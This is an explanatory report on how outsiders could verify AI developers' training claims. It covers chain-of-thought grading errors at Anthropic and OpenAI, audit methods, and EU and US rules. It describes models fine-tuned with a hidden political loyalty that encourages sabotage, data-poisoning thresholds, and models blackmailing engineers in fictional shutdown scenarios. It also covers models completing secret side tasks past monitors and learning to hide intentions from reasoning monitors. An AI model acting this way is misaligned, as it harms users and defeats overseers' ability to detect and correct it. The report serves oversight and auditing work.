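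Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models of this kind to see whether auditors could find the loyalty. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts such as sabotage if the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. In other conversations, the models behaved as ordinary assistants. All three showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of conversations where the act would have helped a different politician.

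Auditors who could only question the models did badly. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, with 30 answers from each model per technique. When the auditors did not know which politician a model was loyal to, they found nothing, even if they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When they did know, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of answers from one model. Testing every combination of principal and trigger would take 200,000 conversations, assuming 100 candidates for each and 20 conversations per combination.

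Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each training set were. When 12.5% of the set was poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the top rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three was. These counts are small, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, and a verifier with the data can read far more than 100 conversations.

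An attacker could still spread poisoned examples more thinly than this. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which about 250 documents planted a backdoor during pretraining. If a dataset of a million examples contains 250 bad ones, a random sample of 100 has only a 2.5% chance of including any. The monitor would have to read the whole dataset, and at that scale false alarms also become a problem. However, the loyalty's complexity helps the verifier, because a complex behaviour takes more examples to install. In the same setup, a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase took fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that methods like those in *Subliminal Learning* might let an attacker avoid suspicious-looking examples altogether.

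An auditor with access to the weights can use more methods. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes an exercise in which four teams looked for an objective that Anthropic researchers had trained into a model and taught it to conceal. Three of the teams had the weights and samples of the training data. Lamerton and Roger say that methods that examine a model's internal workings can recover hidden objectives in such exercises, but they did not try these methods on their own models.

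*Secretly loyal AIs* (2025) defines the threat as a model that hides its loyalty from detection methods such as tests of its behaviour or internal workings. If a model can do this, the training records are the main evidence left. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests the condition that nobody can make unauthorised or secret edits to the weights, training data or training infrastructure. Records could support this condition, since a verifier could use commitments and tamper-evident logs to look for such edits.

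Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes a related plan for the company's own use. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027. AI systems would search these records for signs that insiders, attackers or AI models had manipulated the training. By October, the company had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The prototype could detect weights swapped after training, but not a loyalty planted earlier, because the checked weights would already contain it.

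Neither kind of check helps much if the people in charge authorised the loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that even executives have restricted access to the training pipeline, and that governments get their evaluation tools from sources independent of the systems they evaluate. Governments also have a conflict of interest. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* argues that every institution now positioned to evaluate frontier models belongs to the US executive branch, so these agencies have every reason to look for models that favour a company or a foreign state, but not for models that favour the executive branch.

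### From the objective to the goal

Suppose a verifier confirms every part of the claim and finds no hidden objective. The developer might then argue as follows.

1. Training rewarded the model for following the principles.
2. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. So the model tends to follow the principles on tasks like those in training.
4. So following the principles is the model's goal, and it will do so in new situations as well.

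The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4, because different goals can produce the same behaviour on every training task. A model that aims to be honest and a model that aims to satisfy the grader will earn the same reward whenever the grader can tell truth from falsehood. They behave differently when a lie would get past the grader, but if training includes no such case, the reward does not favour either goal. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the Model Spec that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in new situations.

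Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this gap experimentally in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing a set of principles, after pretraining but before the fine-tuning that teaches a model to behave well. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents had described. A verifier that checked only the fine-tuning would have found the same data and objective in both logs.

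Training directly against a known problem can leave the same gap. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where engineers were about to shut them down. It reports that training on very similar prompts could significantly reduce the rate of blackmail, but did not improve the model's results on a broader held-out assessment.

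The same research also provides the best reply to the objection. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved the model's behaviour, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. Training only on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough. So some kinds of training carry over to new situations better than others, and a verifier who knows which kind the developer used can have more confidence in step 4.

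The reply makes step 4 more probable, but these tests measure how a model behaves in the situations researchers thought to try, and a model that behaves well only when the grader might catch it could pass many of them. Verifying the objective is still useful, partly because it shows how much weight the test results deserve. A good score on a published safety test is evidence that the training carried over if the log contains no prompts resembling that test, but it means little if the log contains thousands of them.

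### What access an outsider needs

| Part of the claim | What the outsider needs | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the principles | Every version used, including unpublished guidelines | Compare the hash with one published before the run |
| Training examples | Examples that the verifier picks from the committed data, with a record of how the developer made each one | Read them and replay the steps that used them |
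| Grader's instructions | The full prompt, a hash of the grader's weights and a way to run it | Re-score logged attempts, with a second grader or people as a comparison |
| Reward code | The source code, including any rescaling of scores | Run it on the logged scores and compare the rewards |
| Weight of each grader | Each grader's separate score for every attempt | Calculate the variance shares for each type of task |
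| Share of updates affected | The log of every stage after pretraining | Count the updates and replay a sample |
| No competing or hidden objective | A list of all graders, all the training data, the weights, and an account of any other training | Search the data, examine the model's internal workings and check that the log is complete |

Some of this access would be easy for a developer to give. For 1,000 steps with 4,096 attempts each, the scores from three graders come to about 12 million numbers, or 49 megabytes. An auditor could calculate the variance shares from that file without seeing the weights, the prompts or any user's data. But the auditor would have to trust the scores until it had re-run the graders on a sample of the attempts. That requires access to the graders and the sampled attempts, which developers are likely to guard much more closely.

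## The claim that models' reasoning was not graded in training

The claim that no grader saw a model's reasoning traces is much simpler than the claim that a developer trained the model on its principles, which has at least six parts, some with no natural pass mark. The developer's own files can show whether the trace reached the grader in each training attempt. Developers avoid rewarding or penalising traces because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them instead of dropping them. That would undermine the monitoring of traces, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes as a promising but fragile way to spot a model that intends to misbehave.

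The clearest test so far of a safety-relevant training claim is the claim that models' reasoning was not graded in training. In 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI reported that some of their graders had accidentally received reasoning traces.

### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, says the company does not train against its models' reasoning traces, "with two exceptions". One was a technical error in some training environments that gave the reward code access to traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The faulty environments covered operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

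Anthropic had checked its environments before training, looking for ways to cheat and for rewards that did not match the prompts. It fixed many problems, but the faulty environments still went into the run.

The other exception was in fine-tuning, where Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models as training examples and some of the filters that selected them had access to the traces. A filter gives no reward, but it can still shape a model's traces by determining which ones the model learns to imitate. The claim therefore has to cover filters as well as graders, because a developer could truthfully say that no grader had access to the traces and still have selected for traces that looked good.

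Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, describes two earlier cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). In the first, a separate error exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing the error.

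In the second case, Claude Opus 4's traces had also influenced its training signal, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with clearing up the confusion. An auditor who found those traces in the grader's input could not have called their presence an error without knowing what Anthropic had intended.

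Anthropic does not know whether the 8% error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The model did no worse at mathematics when Anthropic replaced its traces with paraphrases, so their exact wording probably did not carry hidden useful information. But in SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long traces, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers this a modest but notable increase in the model's ability to control what its traces contain. Neither test compares Mythos Preview with a copy trained without the error, so neither can show what effect the error had.

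Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview was safe did not depend much on the model's reasoning traces, but was more worried about what the errors implied for other safety claims. If a company cannot make sure that training follows its plan, it may also train on material it meant to reserve for safety tests, and then overestimate how safe the model is.

### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

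OpenAI found its own error with an automated system that looks for graders with access to reasoning traces. It ran the system on past training runs and published the results in May 2026. Redwood, which had commented on a draft, published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, which are the complete records of the model's attempts.

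Redwood's earlier post about Anthropic praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping this kind of pressure off its models' traces. The post noted that OpenAI's models, such as o3, seemed quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave. Traces that look candid in some models are therefore weak evidence of what graders saw during the training of others.

OpenAI argued that the error had probably done little damage. It said that the grader's access to the traces had no easily measured effect on its rewards, and that the company's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can identify what a model is doing, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

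Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer said that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The evidence ruled out a large effect, and he had no major objection to how OpenAI calculated the score.

His remaining doubts were about effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect. The company had compared graders that saw the trace with graders that did not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the trace and had slightly different prompts. If two such graders would disagree 3% of the time anyway, the comparison could easily miss an extra 1% caused by the trace. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. In that case, the trace could have changed the reward unnoticed on up to

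10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

An effect could also be concentrated in the traces that matter most. Redwood imagined a model that mentions a goal of seizing power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that marks down only those. Those attempts would make up 0.0015% of the total, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its other traces, so the monitorability score would stay the same. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the error had suppressed such statements.

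Even then, Redwood thought, the model's traces would probably reveal any attempt to do something damaging. Losing early evidence that the model had bad goals would be worse, and later models trained on its outputs might pick up the same goals.

OpenAI also tested how much training on reasoning traces it takes to change them. All but one of its experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident a trace sounds. But rare admissions of bad goals might disappear with less training, and Redwood wanted experiments on those.

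### What Redwood had to take on trust

The first draft left out information that Redwood needed to judge OpenAI's main claims. OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but some of its reassurances still depended on evidence it did not share. For example, its staff told the reviewer that they thought the suppressed-goal scenario was unlikely, but could not tell him why. The amount of reinforcement learning was also commercially sensitive. Without that figure, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether 1.5% of the attempts was a little training or more than most published experiments on the subject had used.

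The strength of OpenAI's case therefore depends on how much the reader trusts the company. Redwood judged the post very reasonable if the missing facts support OpenAI, and somewhat weaker if readers ignore every claim made without evidence. It called the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure people. A regulator may have to read the post with that suspicion.

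The disclosures are fairly strong evidence that the errors happened, since both companies were admitting something embarrassing. They are much weaker evidence that no other errors happened. OpenAI's scan could find only the kinds of exposure it was built to detect, and there is no public measurement of how many it misses.

### Two checks on what graders see

Redwood's post about Anthropic suggests two ways to find such errors. Neither requires replaying any training.

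The first is to read a random sample of the exact inputs that the graders received. Redwood thought that 100 would probably have been enough to catch the 8% error, provided that the reader knew traces were not supposed to be there. The formula for sampling a training log gives the chance of seeing at least one exposed trace:

| Share of inputs containing a trace | Chance of finding one in 100 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
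|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

By the same formula, if 100 random inputs contain no traces, the verifier can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all inputs do. To support the statement that graders saw fewer than 0.01% of traces, the verifier would need about 30,000 clean inputs. A random sample cannot confirm that no grader saw a trace, so a developer should state the share that its checks can rule out.

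Sampling the end of training separately helps here, as it does with replays, and Redwood also suggests it. If exposed traces made up 0.01% of the inputs in a whole run but all fell in its last 1%, they would be 1% of the inputs in that part, and about 300 samples from it would give a 95% chance of finding one. The 8% error came from particular environments, so reading a few inputs from every environment would probably have revealed it too.

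The second check can run automatically on far more attempts.

1. The verifier takes a random attempt from the log and rewrites its trace, leaving the answer and all the model's actions unchanged.
2. It runs the reward code on both versions.
3. It compares the two rewards. To allow for randomness in the grader, it also scores the original version several times.

If altering the trace changes the reward by more than the usual variation, the trace is reaching the grader. This check also works for complicated reward code, where a person reading one grader's prompt might miss that the trace affects the reward by another route.

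However, rewriting traces to see whether scores change can miss a grader that sees the trace but usually ignores it. Suppose that 1.5% of attempts go to such a grader, and that rewriting the trace changes its score only 1% of the time. The verifier would have to rewrite traces in about 20,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one change, whereas reading about 200 grader inputs would give the same chance of finding a trace. The verifier could improve the odds of seeing a change by inserting text into the traces that a grader would be unlikely to ignore, such as a plan to cheat on the task.

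Redwood estimated that someone at Anthropic could have noticed the 8% error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that one person would have needed a couple of weeks to set up a process to catch most faulty environments before training. Redwood called its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation, but even ten times as much staff time would cost little compared with training a leading model.

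An outside auditor could run both checks without seeing the model's weights. The auditor would need the exact grader inputs, which the developer must save during the run, and a way to execute the reward code. The auditor would also have to choose the samples from a log it has reason to trust, since a dishonest developer could delete the reasoning traces from the saved inputs or leave out the affected attempts.

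### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed making such checks part of a broader argument for continuing to train a model. In its post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

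The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can edit them, and should review training data both by hand and with AI agents. These transcripts would help an auditor run the two checks, as long as they included what each grader received. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a fine-tuning filter like the one Anthropic disclosed.

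In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment. Such a safety case relies partly on reading the model's reasoning traces, so if those traces had been graded in training by mistake and nobody had noticed, that would weaken the whole case.

Keeping traces away from graders is not enough to keep a model easy to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without writing a trace. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what their traces contain. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent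 models will become harder to monitor through their traces.

Redwood had raised a similar concern in its review. Training a model to give acceptable answers can change its reasoning traces even when no grader sees them, and a new model can learn uninformative traces from an older one. Redwood thought either effect might well matter more than OpenAI's accident. Anthropic acknowledges the second effect for Mythos Preview, which learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had in turn learned from others, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

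InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show adequate safeguards before their models pass set levels of capability, and that the criteria for the first level focus on monitorability. If this proposal became a shared standard, developers would have a commercial reason to overstate how readable their models' traces are.

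No outsider has yet published a check of what either company's graders saw. METR and Redwood spent three weeks examining OpenAI's systems in July and August. But The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they studied how the company monitors its agents and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

A more relevant review began with an agreement signed on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Two of the claims they will assess are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI will give them training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of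 changes during training. To test for grading errors directly, they would also need the grader inputs and the reward code.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect what readers can judge. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees, it can't publish it until OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

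## What regulators and outside auditors can demand to see

Apollo can examine OpenAI's training records only because OpenAI agreed. A regulator can compel developers to hand over information, but most laws so far require developers to make statements that no one is required to check.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation (European Union, 2024). Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, "what the model is designed to optimise for", and the type and provenance of the provider's data.

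A developer could satisfy the wording about optimisation in the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* with one phrase, such as "predicting the next token, then giving helpful and safe answers". The annex doesn't mention graders, their instructions or their weight in the reward. However, its opening line scales the documentation duty to the model's size and risk profile, so the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, could argue that a leading model calls for more detail. The public would not see that detail, because providers give the documentation to the AI Office on request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

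The public gets a summary of the training content, like the form Anthropic filled in for Claude Opus 5. The summary covers data but not graders, so even an accurate one would leave out the training objective. A reader who knew that a developer had used a large source could notice if the summary omitted it, but could not check whether a particular paper was in the data.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and request access, which can include source code. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever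 is higher.

The AI Office could use these powers to expose a false statement about a training objective, but only if it asked for the records behind the statement. If a developer described its principles grader and left out a competing one, its statement would look complete. To find the omission, the AI Office would have to request the reward code and the scores from each grader, and the developer would choose which files to send. Source code would show that a grader existed, but not which training runs used it.

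### The first requests and what followed

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the AI Office asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary and had not taken part in informal talks with it. It asked these companies for detailed summaries and an explanation of how they comply with copyright law.

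The second set of requests asked companies for a statement they had not yet made, so there was nothing yet to check for accuracy. Some of the companies may have been legally allowed to wait, since models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system but risks a fine if it sends a misleading answer. But under Article 91, which covers the models themselves, providers must answer.

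Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October, and notes that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, which would reduce its reliance on what developers tell it. Those tests would examine finished models, so they would provide only limited evidence of how the models were trained. The AI Office's new whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions, may be more useful for checking training claims, because an engineer who set up a run knows which graders it used.

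On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a developer. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access would be appropriate for these evaluators, giving training data and advance notice of new training methods as examples. It also asks on what grounds a developer might redact a report.

### American laws and the White House accord

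California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets since January 2026. The summary must state, among other things, where the data came from, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. AB 2013 does not assign any agency to test the summaries, so a false one would probably be discovered only through a leak or a lawsuit.

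Two other California measures, both introduced in 2025, deal with the people who would do the testing. SB 813 originally provided for state-approved private bodies to certify developers, who would get some protection in lawsuits in return. AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A registry can help a regulator identify who carried out an audit, but it doesn't give the auditor access to anything.

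Unlike AB 2013, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. How much those audits help verify training claims will depend on their scope. If auditors only check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, they will examine a claim about graders only if the framework includes it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly regulates what developers say, as AB 2013 does. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

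In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to independent evaluation, but each company negotiates access with its evaluators.

| Rule | What the developer discloses | Who can check it | Would a false statement about training come out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Annex XI | Training methods, data and what the model is optimised for, to the AI Office | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Possibly, if it requests the underlying records |
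| EU training summary | Kinds of data, to the public | The AI Office | Perhaps for a large source, hardly for one document |
| California AB 2013 | A summary of datasets, to the public | No assigned body | Only by a leak, a lawsuit or luck |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework and serious incidents | The state | Unlikely, unless an incident reveals it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Evidence for an annual audit, from 2028 | An independent auditor | Only if the audit covers training |
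| White House accord | Whatever the company and its evaluator agree | The evaluator | Depends on the access |

The Federal Trade Commission and the courts can also obtain a developer's internal files, but only when there are grounds for a case.

### What outside reviewers have found so far

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what private access can add to a public document. In May, METR examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a staff survey, in which METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR considered the survey weak evidence in any case, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

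According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on an earlier review for that one. In the earlier review, it had seen five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone with only the public report could have criticised the reasoning but would have had more trouble finding the miscount.

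Giving outside auditors more access does not always give the public more evidence. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had been most informative for the conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

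METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No documentation law by itself produces this kind of public review, in which an auditor accepts the developer's main conclusion but disputes a supporting one. However, these reviews assessed risk and the pace of research, and did not try to confirm a training objective.

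### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By December the two companies had kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier see less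 but can publish freely, while those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists what Apollo will receive, and Mowshowitz quotes the terms for METR and Goodfire. Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

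| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it can see of training | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with rewards and available reasoning traces, checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce | A large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
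| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's access comes closest to what someone would need to verify a training objective. With the rewards and traces from the same attempts, Apollo could look for signs that a grader was reacting to the reasoning. If the "relevant code" includes the reward code, Apollo could also rewrite traces and directly compare the rewards before and after. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and a grader's prompt could plausibly count as intellectual property.

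Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Limits on talking to staff especially affect the search for omissions, because an evaluator can check the files it receives for errors but may need to talk to an engineer to learn that a file is missing.

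Full access can give auditors more material than they can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than their own. A reinforcement learning log would be even larger. An evaluator of a training objective would do better to request random samples and a short list of statistics than the whole archive.

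An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against significant commercial ties like these. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

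### How much assurance an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four audit levels, which offer a way to describe how much an evaluator could have missed. An audit at the highest level should withstand deliberate deception. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

Transluce's six-week pilot looks most like the first level. METR's position at Anthropic could support an audit at the second, since its staff can follow a question from one internal system to another. Neither arrangement reaches the third level without an account of the developer's computing power. An audit report should state which level the audit reached along with its conclusion, because "We found no competing grader" is a much weaker statement if the auditor could not have detected a run that the developer left out of the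 records.

### Secrecy and access

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping training details from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that explaining what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That would worsen the risk METR was studying. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

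If a developer published a grader's full prompt, it could end up in the training data of later models, which might learn what the grader scores highly.

These arguments against publication apply much less to showing the material to a few vetted people on the developer's premises. Every extra person with access adds some risk of a leak, but a developer can reduce that risk by using its own devices and a secure room, as OpenAI is doing. It also already trusts many employees with the same files.

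Auditors say that access to only the final model comes too late and reveals too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the last checkpoint before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, and that models may notice when they are being tested. The argument is even stronger for claims about a training objective, because different objectives can produce the same behaviour in every test.

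Several arrangements give auditors evidence while keeping it from competitors:

- The auditor sees everything and publishes its conclusions, together with a statement of what the developer removed and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR already works this way at Anthropic.
- Someone other than the auditor receives the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator would be a better recipient, since that committee belongs to the organisation under review.
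- The auditor publishes a hash of the unredacted report. If the AI Office later obtained the report, it could confirm that nobody had changed it.
- The auditor sends a program to the developer's machines and takes away only the results, such as each grader's share of the variance in reward.

The last of these suits training objectives well because the shares reveal little that a competitor could use. The auditor would still have to check a sample of the scores.

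### What a regulator could confirm today

The AI Office is in the strongest legal position of any regulator to test the claim "we trained this model to follow our published principles". It could require the developer to hand over the principles, the graders' instructions, the reward code and a file of scores, by arguing that it needs them to assess the documentation. Its experts could then check these materials against one another.

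If the developer's records were genuine, these checks could confirm that the grader existed and show what it rewarded and how much it counted in the logged attempts. They would probably expose an honest mistake such as the 8% error at Anthropic, and they could show that a true statement about the objective was badly misleading. None of them requires new cryptography or special chips. But Mondaq's list of topics for the August requests does not include training objectives, so outsiders have no reason to think the Commission has tried these checks.

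The same regulator could not confirm that the records were complete, or that the run they describe produced the model in use, because nobody has yet shown that verification methods work on reinforcement learning at the scale of a leading model. A dishonest developer could submit false records that are consistent with each other. For now, the main deterrents are the number of employees who would have to keep the secret and the size of the fine if one of them revealed it.
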